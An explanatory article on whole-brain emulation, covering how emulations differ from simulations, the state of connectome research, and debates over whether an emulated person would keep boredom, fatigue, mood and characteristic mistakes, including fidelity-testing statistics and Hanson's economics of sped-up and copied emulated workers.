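# Which Human Traits a Whole-Brain Emulation Would Keep: Boredom, Emotion, Error and Creativity

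## What a whole-brain emulation is

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Popular writing and science fiction usually call the process of making one "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Researchers study the idea because neuroscientists could run almost any experiment on a working emulation, and because software is easy to copy, so one emulated person could fill many jobs at once.

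People expect a machine to be exact and tireless, and a human being to get bored and tired, have good and bad days, make mistakes and sometimes come up with something new. An emulation of a human brain is both a machine and a human being, and which of these expectations fit it depends first on what the model copies and in how much detail.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another machine or program. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the term to brains. It distinguishes emulation, which mimics a system's internal causes at some chosen level of description, from simulation, which mimics the outward results those causes produce.

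Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal definition. Suppose a system has a state x at each moment. A rule f turns the present state and the incoming signals I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). For a brain, x would be the condition of all its neurons and synapses, f the biology that changes them from one moment to the next, and g the process that turns brain activity into speech and movement. A model with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same input. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f. The states can take different forms, such as numbers in memory instead of voltages across membranes, provided that they correspond one to one. The outputs then agree because the internal processes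 match. Because brains are noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom relax this strict definition for them and require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But it has no access to the writer's brain, and the diary contains far too little information to determine that brain's state. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably generate a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

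The same test applies to temperament. A model trained on a person's diary may well write that it is bored, because the diarist often wrote that. The sentence is evidence about the diary, but it doesn't show whether anything in the model loses energy or interest when a task is dull.

Press labels do not always follow this usage. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would learn patterns in recorded activity without copying anyone's wiring, so even if it predicted well, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms.

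### Scanning, interpreting and running

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, whole-brain emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan to build a model, and run the model on a computer.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the standard method, in which technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

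To turn a connectome into a running model, builders also need to know what kind of cell each neuron is, how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. These properties depend on molecules that electron microscopy barely shows, such as neurotransmitters and their receptors. In small animals, researchers can get some of this information by recording the living brain before they slice it, and can use the same recordings to check the finished model. No foreseeable technique will record every neuron in a brain as large as a mouse's, so builders would have to infer function from structure, a problem that Zanichelli and colleagues call unsolved.

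Running the model takes a large computer and a body model, which is a simulated or robotic body that supplies senses and movement, usually with some environment around it. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that the brain and some parts of the body will be enough for accurate behaviour. This assumption matters a lot for emotion, which involves the heart, gut and hormones as well as the brain.

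### How much detail

An emulator of an old computer reproduces the bits in the computer's memory and what the processor does to them. It ignores the electronics, because they make no difference to the program. Anyone emulating a brain likewise has to decide what can be ignored, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the choice of "relevant properties" a crucial issue. They list eleven levels of description, from coarsest to finest, adapted from a scale that John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 5 to level 9, each level adds detail to the one before.

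| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as modules, with the connections typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
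| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, voltages, currents and the state of modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also the way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where the complexes sit inside the cell |
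| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A coarse model of the brain needs little computing power, but its builders must already understand what each brain area computes. Builders of a more detailed model can rely on well-understood physics instead, but they need enormous amounts of data and computation.

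In an informal poll, workshop participants generally put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6, though two had more hope for coarser models and two others suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that fully accounting for ion channels and chemical messengers probably required level 6 or finer. These were the opinions of a small group of invited experts in 2007, unsupported by experiment. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details are necessary among the field's central unsolved problems.

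The differences between levels 4 and 6 matter for human traits because the levels treat neuromodulators differently. These are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how neurons and circuits respond, and much of the science of mood and motivation concerns them. A level 4 model need not include them. Level 5 adds their effects on the cell, and level 6 adds their concentrations. Two teams could therefore both work within the workshop's consensus and build minds with quite different temperaments.

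Whole-brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level below which a model can replace the details with a summary without changing what happens above. Computers have such a level, since the logic of a program does not depend on the exact currents in the circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains turned out to be like them in this respect, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

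### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom grade success in steps, starting from an inventory of the brain's parts. Four of the later criteria bear on human traits.

A "species generic" emulation (criterion 4) shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation (5) resembles one particular brain's activity more than any other brain's, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, the roadmap suggests checking whether people who know the animal can recognise it in the emulation. A "social role-fit" emulation (6a) can do all the tasks of a job normally done by a human. In the extreme case, people who knew the original person could not tell the emulation's answers from that person's. A "mind" emulation (6b) has conscious experiences of the kind the original brain would have had.

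Criteria 4 and 5 measure fidelity, or how closely an emulation matches the original, including its weaknesses. Getting bored and making slips are as typical of the species as talking, so a model that never did either would fall short of criterion 4. An emulation of an irritable man would have to be irritable to meet criterion 5. The job-based part of 6a doesn't require such fidelity, since an employer could be satisfied with an emulated bookkeeper who had lost the capacity for boredom. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that it is not obvious how the criteria relate to one another, and some of the disagreement over what emulations would be like comes from people having different criteria in mind.

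Outsiders can check everything up to 6a from behaviour and brain activity, without taking a position on the nature of mind. Criterion 6b, which concerns conscious states, assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. An emulation might sigh, lose concentration, ask for other work and do everything else a bored person does, and philosophers could still dispute whether it felt bored. The roadmap leaves 6a and 6b largely unexamined, and Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality.

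### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could build a whole-brain emulation without first understanding how minds work. The builders would need a database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. Their example is rhythmic brain activity. If coherent rhythms matter for thought, and if they arise from the properties of neurons and networks, then a correct model of the neurons and networks will produce the rhythms even if its makers have never heard of them.

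An emulation should reproduce unwanted traits by default, just as it reproduces rhythms. If the tendency to lose interest in a repetitive task arises from the way neurons and synapses interact, a model that reproduces those interactions will lose interest too. Its makers cannot just leave the tendency out, because no part of the database is labelled "boredom". They would have to find the mechanism and remove it without damaging whatever else it does.

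Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some functional understanding, at least enough to recognise which data are relevant. A team that does not know what boredom depends on cannot remove it deliberately, but might well lose it by accident if it scans too coarsely or leaves out a chemical that seemed unimportant.

### Where the field stands

The best-mapped animal is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes from different individuals. They also describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that covers 136 of the neurons in considerable detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Even in an animal this uniform, two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.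 Nobody yet knows how much this matters to a model, but criterion 5 requires a map of the individual.

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished connectome. In September 2026 an international consortium published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, using data it had released in 2025. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) counts 166,700 neurons, calls the map the largest whole-brain connectome to date, and puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years. All the neurons come from a single fly, as Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* notes, whereas the pioneering worm map of 1986 combined sections from several animals.

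Zanichelli and colleagues report that Philip Shiu's group used an earlier connectome, of a female fly, to model more than 127,000 neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The group tuned only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, and the model agreed with experiment on 91 per cent of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for a model based almost entirely on wiring. However, the predictions concerned short responses to a stimulus. Every neuron in the model stays silent until something stimulates it, so the model has no resting activity in which a lasting mood could show. A fly model that the company Eon Systems presented in March 2026 also has a simulated body that walks and grooms, but the model cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

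Maps of vertebrate brains are much less complete. By September 2025, several teams had imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, but were still correcting the reconstruction. The largest dense map of a mouse brain, which has some 70 million neurons, covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons. Its largest map at the resolution of synapses also covered about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and researchers had fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells in it. Images of an entire human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

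A lack of data now limits brain emulation more than computing power does. Teams have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with simplified neurons and without actual human wiring. Most models still omit neuromodulators. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them, and some properties were missing from every model. Because there is no complete emulation to study, evidence about which human traits one would keep has to come from neuroscience and psychology research on living brains, and from arguments about what a copy would carry over.

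Those arguments have produced three main views. The first is that a faithful copy of a person would keep every trait, including the tiresome ones. The second is that emulations would work tirelessly and reliably, much as people expect machines to. The third is that a copy of the wiring would lack mood and motivation, because these depend on chemistry and a body, which a connectome leaves out.

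## The view that a faithful copy keeps every trait

On this view, a woman who bores easily and always misspells "necessary" would go on doing both as an emulation. Nobody would have to program the boredom or the spelling mistake, because they come with the brain. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The causal workings of a person's brain produce that person's behaviour.
2. A whole-brain emulation reproduces those workings.
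3. Traits such as moodiness, a low tolerance for boredom and a proneness to certain mistakes are patterns in behaviour.
4. Therefore, an emulation has the traits of the person it copies.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, apply the same reasoning to mental illness. They assume that all mental functions are brain functions, that the human brain is prone to mental disorder, and that an emulation by definition replicates the brain's functions. It follows that the emulation of a healthy person could later develop a mental disorder, just as the person could have. They leave aside people who are already ill, since an exact copy of a disordered brain would obviously be disordered too.

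The argument is strongest for a copy that leaves nothing out. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that a one-to-one material copy of a brain appears to meet all their criteria for success, except possibly personal identity. Hardly anyone who accepts that brains produce behaviour would expect such a copy to be more patient than the original. A software emulation differs from that copy by leaving out detail, so anyone who expects it to be free of boredom should be able to say which missing detail removes boredom but leaves the rest of the person working.

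The premise that the brain produces behaviour needs one amendment, since brains work inside bodies. Krzanowski and Krzanowski acknowledge the objection that the mind is a product of the whole body but do not pursue it. The premise is otherwise modest, because the argument concerns only what a bored person does and can succeed even if nobody knows whether the emulation feels bored.

The premise that traits are patterns in behaviour matters because an emulation would not repeat its original's actions one by one. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until two copies are doing different things. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision. Even a perfect emulation would therefore soon act differently from its original. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for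 judging digital copies of people, uses an analogy with the weather and calls the right long-term target "climate fidelity". The copy should match the range of a person's possible responses and how likely each one is. A faithful emulation of a careless typist would make the same kinds of typing errors about as often, but in different words.

### Who decides what is relevant

The weak premise in this view is that an emulation reproduces the brain's workings. Sandberg and Bostrom require a model to contain "all relevant properties" of the brain, so someone has to decide which properties are relevant.

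The decision depends on what the model is for. In their computing example, an emulator that only has to get a calculation right can skip much of what the original machine did along the way, but one that has to recreate an analogue video effect may need a detailed model of the electronics. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, defines an emulation in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* as a system that reproduces all "relevant behaviors" of another by recreating its internal dynamics, and adds that every emulation has a particular goal. A short temper may well be relevant to a person who hopes to live on as an emulation, but it probably isn't to a company that wants cheap translators.

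An emulation meant to be faithful can still get a trait wrong if it leaves out a property of the brain that affects that trait. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Researchers have linked a common variant of its gene to better working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind while using them. A wiring diagram does not show the enzyme, but an emulation that omits its effects could be more or less forgetful than the person it copies. Neuromodulators such as dopamine are the most disputed of these properties.

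Linssen and Koene also mention cell metabolism and the local regulation of blood flow. Their effects on behaviour may be so hard to detect that builders leave these processes out, and builders may not want to copy some limits anyway, such as the brain's finite supply of oxygen. If any part of mental fatigue depends on such limits, the emulation would tire less than the person did, even if nobody intended that.

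Expense adds to the problem, because every extra mechanism requires more data and computing time. Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to offer emulations at different prices and levels of fidelity. The builders of a cheap emulation might sincerely believe they had kept everything relevant.

### Definition and prediction

Krzanowski and Krzanowski acknowledge that their premise about replication is true by definition. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also argues from a definition in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, which replies to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Mandelbaum had argued that emulations without conscious experience might lack real motivation, so nobody would know how to get them to do anything. Hanson answers that an emulation by definition has "the same input-output behavior as a source human brain", so employers could train and reward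 it as they would have the person, whether or not its motives were real.

A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Hanson had answered the wrong argument. Mandelbaum was asking about a copy of the connectome alone, and he had allowed that such a copy of an energetic person might be a "sickly sloth". Hanson had already given a reply of sorts in his post, where he writes that almost everyone in the field expected the wiring alone to be insufficient. A sluggish copy of an energetic person would then be a failed emulation and not count against the claim that emulations keep their originals' traits.

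Nothing could count against a claim defended this way, because if a team built a model of a human brain that never got bored, a defender could reply that it was not an emulation. Hanson's definition is also looser than Sandberg and Bostrom's, since it would include a model that matched a person's inputs and outputs through quite different internal processes. Sandberg and Bostrom would call that a simulation. Krzanowski and Krzanowski concede that the soundness of their argument depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's technical assumptions and on somebody eventually building an emulation.

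The view that a faithful copy keeps every trait yields a prediction only if the copy is described without mentioning the trait. Suppose a team builds a model from a scan of a man's brain, checks it against recordings of his neural activity, and finds that it has his memories and can do his job. They have not looked at his moods, his patience or his typical mistakes. If the view is right, the model will have these traits too. That prediction could easily be wrong. The model might remember the man's wedding and play the piano as he did, but work through the night without complaint.

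The prediction assumes that traits and abilities depend on the same level of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions do not guarantee. They suppose that at some level of detail a complete database of the brain is enough to meet "one or more" of the higher criteria, so a model could meet some and miss others. The prediction is therefore safest for traits that arise from the same fast signalling between neurons as skills do, which probably include characteristic slips of the tongue. It is less safe for traits that depend on slower chemistry, and each trait needs its own evidence.

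### Who holds the view

Sandberg and Bostrom make keeping a person's traits part of their criterion for an individual emulation, but they do not claim that the first working models will meet it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecasts that emulations will be "recognizably human", with the same mental habits and styles as the people whose brains they came from. He argues that brains are too complex and poorly understood for engineers to usefully reorganise an emulated one "beyond a limited set of tweaks". He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though some inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting, may weaken. The forecast depends on this limit to engineering, so it would fail if the tweaks turned out to be powerful.

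In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whom to upload first. They assume that the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original brain and will "therefore inherit the traits" of its owner. If temperament did not carry over, it would hardly matter whom they chose. They look for a volunteer between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict, has long been happy with life, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. Following NASA's selection of astronauts, they also propose a long training period during which the selectors would get to know each candidate.

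The same paper predicts that the emulation will have a "perfect, infallible memory", and it describes a hypothetical military version that needs no sleep or rest. Neither fits the assumption that the emulation inherits the volunteer's traits. The volunteer forgets names and gets tired, and an exact copy of the volunteer's brain should do the same unless somebody changes it. Feygin and colleagues don't explain why a peaceful temperament would survive the copying but forgetfulness would not. They seem to have assumed that the emulation would remember like a computer while keeping the volunteer's temperament.

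### Testing for correspondence

Linssen and Koene assume that people will one day build emulations, and they ask how to measure an emulation's fidelity. They propose giving the person and the emulation the same large set of tests and comparing their score profiles.

Some of the tests would measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their signals vary, how synchronized their firing is, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These measurements can expose faults in the software. For instance, a computer advances a model in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire in an artificial synchrony that gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

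Other tests measure behaviour, and psychologists have used many of them for decades. The N-back task tests working memory by showing a person a series of letters and asking them to respond whenever a letter matches the one a set number of places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly someone changes strategy when the feedback changes. Linssen and Koene would also ask about private memories and test the person's professional skills.

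Linssen and Koene expect an emulation of someone with dyslexia or dyscalculia (a difficulty with numbers) to have the same condition. An emulation that read more fluently than its dyslexic original would fail the test, just as one that read worse would. Likewise, an emulation that made half as many careless mistakes as the original would be a less faithful copy, even though it would be a better worker.

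The fruit fly model that Eon Systems presented in March 2026 shows why behaviour alone is not enough to establish that an emulation has kept a trait. As the Carboncopies Foundation explains, the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. With a body like that, even a random generator's output could be made to look like fly behaviour. A human body model programmed to yawn and slump after eight hours would look tired whatever the emulated neurons were doing. Testers would have to trace the yawn back to the emulated brain before counting it as evidence of fatigue.

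Most of Linssen and Koene's examples are tests of ability, and many are short. Boredom and fatigue develop over time, so testing either would require a long, dull session and a comparison of how far each score fell between the first hour and the last. No standard set of tests for emulations exists yet, and Linssen and Koene add that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

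### The personalised Turing test

Friends and relatives notice traits that no psychologist has a test for, so Sandberg and Bostrom mention a "personalized Turing test" in which the judges are people who know the emulated person. In the ordinary version, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Recent experiments with language models give an idea of how much a pass would prove. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that used ten years of one author's personal messages to imitate that author. Twenty friends and colleagues acted as judges, each chatting with two unnamed participants about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Set topics discouraged questions that only the real author could have answered.

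The judges picked the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against friends who were also pretending to be the author, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Both results are consistent with guessing, though the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference. The system contained no model of anyone's brain, yet people who knew the author could not reliably detect it, so a short typed conversation cannot distinguish an emulation from a good simulation.

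Acquaintances are better at recognizing real replies in some settings. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), which also used one volunteer's private messages, five strangers chose the best simulated replies about as often as the real ones, or more often. Seven people who knew the volunteer chose the real replies significantly more often than the best simulated ones.

None of these judges had a chance to observe these traits. A ten-minute conversation is too short for anyone to get bored or tired, and typed messages hide most signs of mood. A personalised Turing test of an emulation would have to last for weeks and include dull work and bad news, and testers would still need to examine the network to find out what produced the answers.

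Simulations can also predict people's answers about themselves well but their behaviour poorly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults by giving a language model their surveys and the transcripts of two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted 72.8 per cent of the participants' answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. In economic games played for real money, however, they stayed closer than the participants to the choices that earn the most. Giving the model more information about each person did not correct this, whereas a faithful emulation should make the same unprofitable choices as its original.

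### Changes caused by the upload

Linssen and Koene warn that leaving a biological body behind could change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, and so alter test results. If an emulation scored as gloomier than the original, testers would not know whether the emulation was inaccurate or the person was reacting to a drastic change in circumstances.

For this reason they suggest giving the first tests right after the upload, under well-defined conditions. The emulation would have had little time to form a new idea of itself, so any differences would mostly reflect the new hardware and software. This should work well for reading speed or memory, but it is less convincing for mood, because learning that they are now a computer model could upset a person within minutes.

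Such a reaction would not refute the view that a faithful copy keeps every trait. An anxious man's emulation ought to be anxious about having been uploaded, because he would have been. But the usual scanning method destroys the original brain, so nobody could test the man and his emulation side by side. Researchers would have to compare the emulation's scores with those from tests the man took while alive.

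### How close a match to ask for

People do not always give the same answers twice. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey questions after two weeks, participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. A perfect emulation would presumably match a person's earlier answers about as often, so it would be unreasonable to ask for 100 per cent.

For tests that give a numerical score, psychologists express this consistency as retest reliability. They test a group of people twice and calculate how much of the variation in the scores comes from lasting differences between the people:

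reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

A result of 1 means everyone got the same score both times, and a result near 0 means the first score is almost no help in predicting the second.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, measured this for the Stroop test, a common test of attention. Participants see the name of a colour, such as "red", and report the colour of the letters. Most people are slower when the two conflict, and their average delay, known as the Stroop effect, shows how much trouble they have ignoring the word. Two groups of students, of 47 and 56, took the test twice, three weeks apart, with 240 conflicting and 240 matching words each time. The reliability of the Stroop effect was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other.

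A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published more than a century ago shows what this means for emulations. It gives the correlation that testers can expect to observe between two sets of scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first set × reliability of the second set)

Suppose that a hundred people and their emulations each take the Stroop test once. The emulations are perfect, so the true correlation is 1, and they are also as variable from day to day as the people, so both reliabilities are 0.60. The observed correlation is then 1 × √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.60. With the other group's figure it would be 0.66. Testers who demanded 0.9 would reject perfect copies. (The figures are approximate, because Hedge and colleagues' measure also counts a general improvement through practice as inconsistency.)

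The formula also shows that emulations could match the originals too well. If emulations had each person's typical Stroop cost but none of the day-to-day variation, their own reliability would be 1, and the observed correlation with the originals would rise to √(0.60 × 1), or about 0.77. That is higher than the originals' correlation with themselves, which is 0.60. A correlation clearly above 0.60 would thus be a reason to suspect that the emulations had lost some of that variation.

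The test is even less precise for a single person. Hedge and colleagues estimated the typical measurement error of one Stroop cost at 21 milliseconds in their first group. The difference between two such scores therefore has a typical error of 21 × √2, or about 30 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of differences should fall within about 58 milliseconds either way. If a woman's Stroop cost was 80 milliseconds before the scan, her emulation could score anything from 22 to 138 without giving grounds to doubt that it was faithful. Averaging four sessions before the scan and four after it would halve that margin if the errors in different sessions were independent.

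The Stroop test has modest reliability partly because nearly everyone shows the effect, and its size varies little between people. This makes the test work well in experiments but poorly for telling people apart, which Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. If an emulation were slower on conflicting words, that would show it had a typical human trait, but very little about whether it was a copy of a particular person.

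Other measures have different ceilings, as these results from the same two groups show:

| Measure | What it records | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker cost | Delay caused by distracting arrows | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stroop cost | Delay caused by a conflicting colour word | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Go/no-go errors | Pressing a key when the rule says not to | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Perseverance | Questionnaire score | 0.73 | 0.78 |
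| Sensation seeking | Questionnaire score | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The go/no-go task looks useful for testing whether an emulation has kept a person's mistakes, because it measures one kind of mistake directly and its scores are fairly stable. Sensation-seeking scores are more stable, but they come from questionnaires, which record how people describe themselves, and a language model can imitate those descriptions.

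The ceiling for a given test also varies. *Validation of an Adaptive Assessment of Executive Functions (Adaptive Cognitive Evaluation-Explorer)* reports a reliability of 0.71 for its version of the Stroop test, with about a week between sessions. The method of analysis can matter more than the interval. For *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 27 people during the Stroop test, in two rounds typically about seven months apart. When they used the usual method, which averages each person's trials before comparing the rounds, the reliability of the brain responses reached only about 0.5 in the more reliable regions. When they used a statistical model that estimated trial-to-trial variation separately, it was close to 1 in many of the same regions.

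That result supports the idea that people's brains differ in lasting ways, which an emulation would have to reproduce. But many of the estimates were very uncertain. Of 400 brain regions, only 39 had a reliability clearly above zero when the researchers averaged the activity across each region, and 80 did when they gave more weight to the most informative parts. To prove that a copy had kept a person's particular lapses of attention, researchers would have to test that person in many sessions before the scan.

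## The view that an emulation would be a tireless and reliable worker

A faithful copy of a person would tire as the person did, but an employer could avoid most of the effects without curing the tiredness. Hanson expects emulations to keep human habits of mind and to work extremely hard, and he attributes much of their output to things that anyone can do with a computer file. In a talk about his book, he treats an emulation as a black box that its owners can turn on and off, copy, erase, and run fast or slowly, but do not know how to edit.

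These operations leave the copied mind unchanged and don't require anyone to understand boredom or fatigue. Combined with a careful choice of whom to copy, they are a much better reason to expect a tireless worker than the common assumption that anything running on a computer must be tireless.

### Running an emulation faster

With good enough hardware, a computer could run the same brain model at many times the speed of a brain. Each step of the model would take less real time but would otherwise be the same.

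Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, later called a fast emulation the simplest example of "speed superintelligence". In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, he writes, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

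An emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain would experience a five-hour afternoon as nearly six years, which is a reasonable time for writing a thesis. It would have to sleep about two thousand times before it finished, and it would have as much opportunity as any other student to get sick of the subject. People outside would hardly notice these breaks, because at that speed a night's sleep takes about three seconds and a two-week holiday takes about two minutes.

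An emulation's rest would still cost money, even when sped up. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so three seconds of very fast sleep would cost as much as eight hours at normal speed. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reviewed Hanson's book on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes an emulation that works at ordinary speed but takes its holidays a thousand times faster, so it can have a week off and be back in ten minutes. The employer would avoid a week's absence but still pay for a week of computing.

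High speed could make boredom worse. Hanson's best guess is that a typical emulation would run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a human customer who takes a minute to reply would keep the emulation waiting for what feels like nearly 17 hours, unless it slows down, pauses or finds something else to do.

Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible as they gain experience, much as old software becomes hard to adapt. He guesses that an emulation would have to retire after a century, or perhaps a few centuries, of its own time. At a million times human speed, a century lasts 53 minutes, so by his guess an emulation would have to retire within a few hours, before finishing Bostrom's millennium of work. Nobody has ever had a career that long, so the limit is speculative.

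### Copying a trained worker

Not all work can be divided among copies. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Copies are more useful when there are many separate jobs to do.

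Employers would need to train an emulation only once, since each copy would start with everything the trained one knew. Bostrom made the same point about artificial minds in general in a 2009 piece for Edge. Copying would also save time in preparing for a particular job. Suppose a lawyer needs 40 hours to read the papers in a case. An emulated lawyer could read them once and then split into a hundred copies, each of which spends an hour on a different question. That takes 140 hours of running time, compared with 4,100 if a hundred lawyers each had to read the papers first.

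Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary little. If ten copies train in different ways, the employer can keep and copy the best one, so one excellent result makes up for nine poor ones, but nothing similar makes up for a bad day once the work begins.

In his talk, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each day, once rested, the plumber split into a thousand copies, and each did a two-hour job. One copy went on to the next day and the others ended. That makes 2,000 hours of plumbing and 22 hours of sleep and leisure per day, so work takes up about 99 per cent of the running time. The copy that starts work each morning is rested and remembers an easy life. Hanson doesn't think this deceives the plumber, who would know the truth if asked.

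### Restarting a rested copy every hour

In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson writes that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. At those rates, a worker who starts at 100 per cent falls to 94 per cent after an hour, having averaged 97 per cent, and needs six minutes' rest to recover. This 66-minute cycle produces as much work as 58.2 minutes at full strength, which is 88 per cent of what a worker who never tired would do in the same time.

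Suppose the employer saves the emulation when it is rested and starts a new copy from that saved state every hour. Each copy runs for an hour, during which its output falls from 100 to 94 per cent. No copy takes a break, so output averages 97 per cent day and night. If the employer runs sixty workers this way and restarts them a minute apart, their combined output hardly varies, because some are always fresh while others are near the end of their hour.

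The table compares this with other ways of running the same worker, using Hanson's rates throughout.

| Working pattern | Running time spent on work | Average performance at work | Output compared with a worker who never tires or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours without a break | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| Six-minute break after each hour of work | 91% | 97% | 88% |
| The same breaks, plus 12 hours a day for sleep and leisure | 45% | 97% | 44% |
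| A rested copy restarted every hour | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Removing breaks raises output by only a tenth, much less than removing sleep and leisure does. The last two rows differ by a factor of 2.2, which agrees with Hanson's estimate that short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour, and at the same rates such a copy would have no reason to take a break. A minute's rest loses nearly a minute's output and raises output in each later minute by about one percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if the worker has at least roughly an hour and a half left to work.

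For these rough figures, Hanson cites a review of research on breaks during the working day (Trougakos and Hideg, 2009) and a model of working hours in construction (Alvanchi and colleagues, 2012). Construction may be a poor guide to how fast an emulated accountant would tire. Alexander checked another citation in the book, for a claim about research funding in general, and found that the study covered only agriculture.

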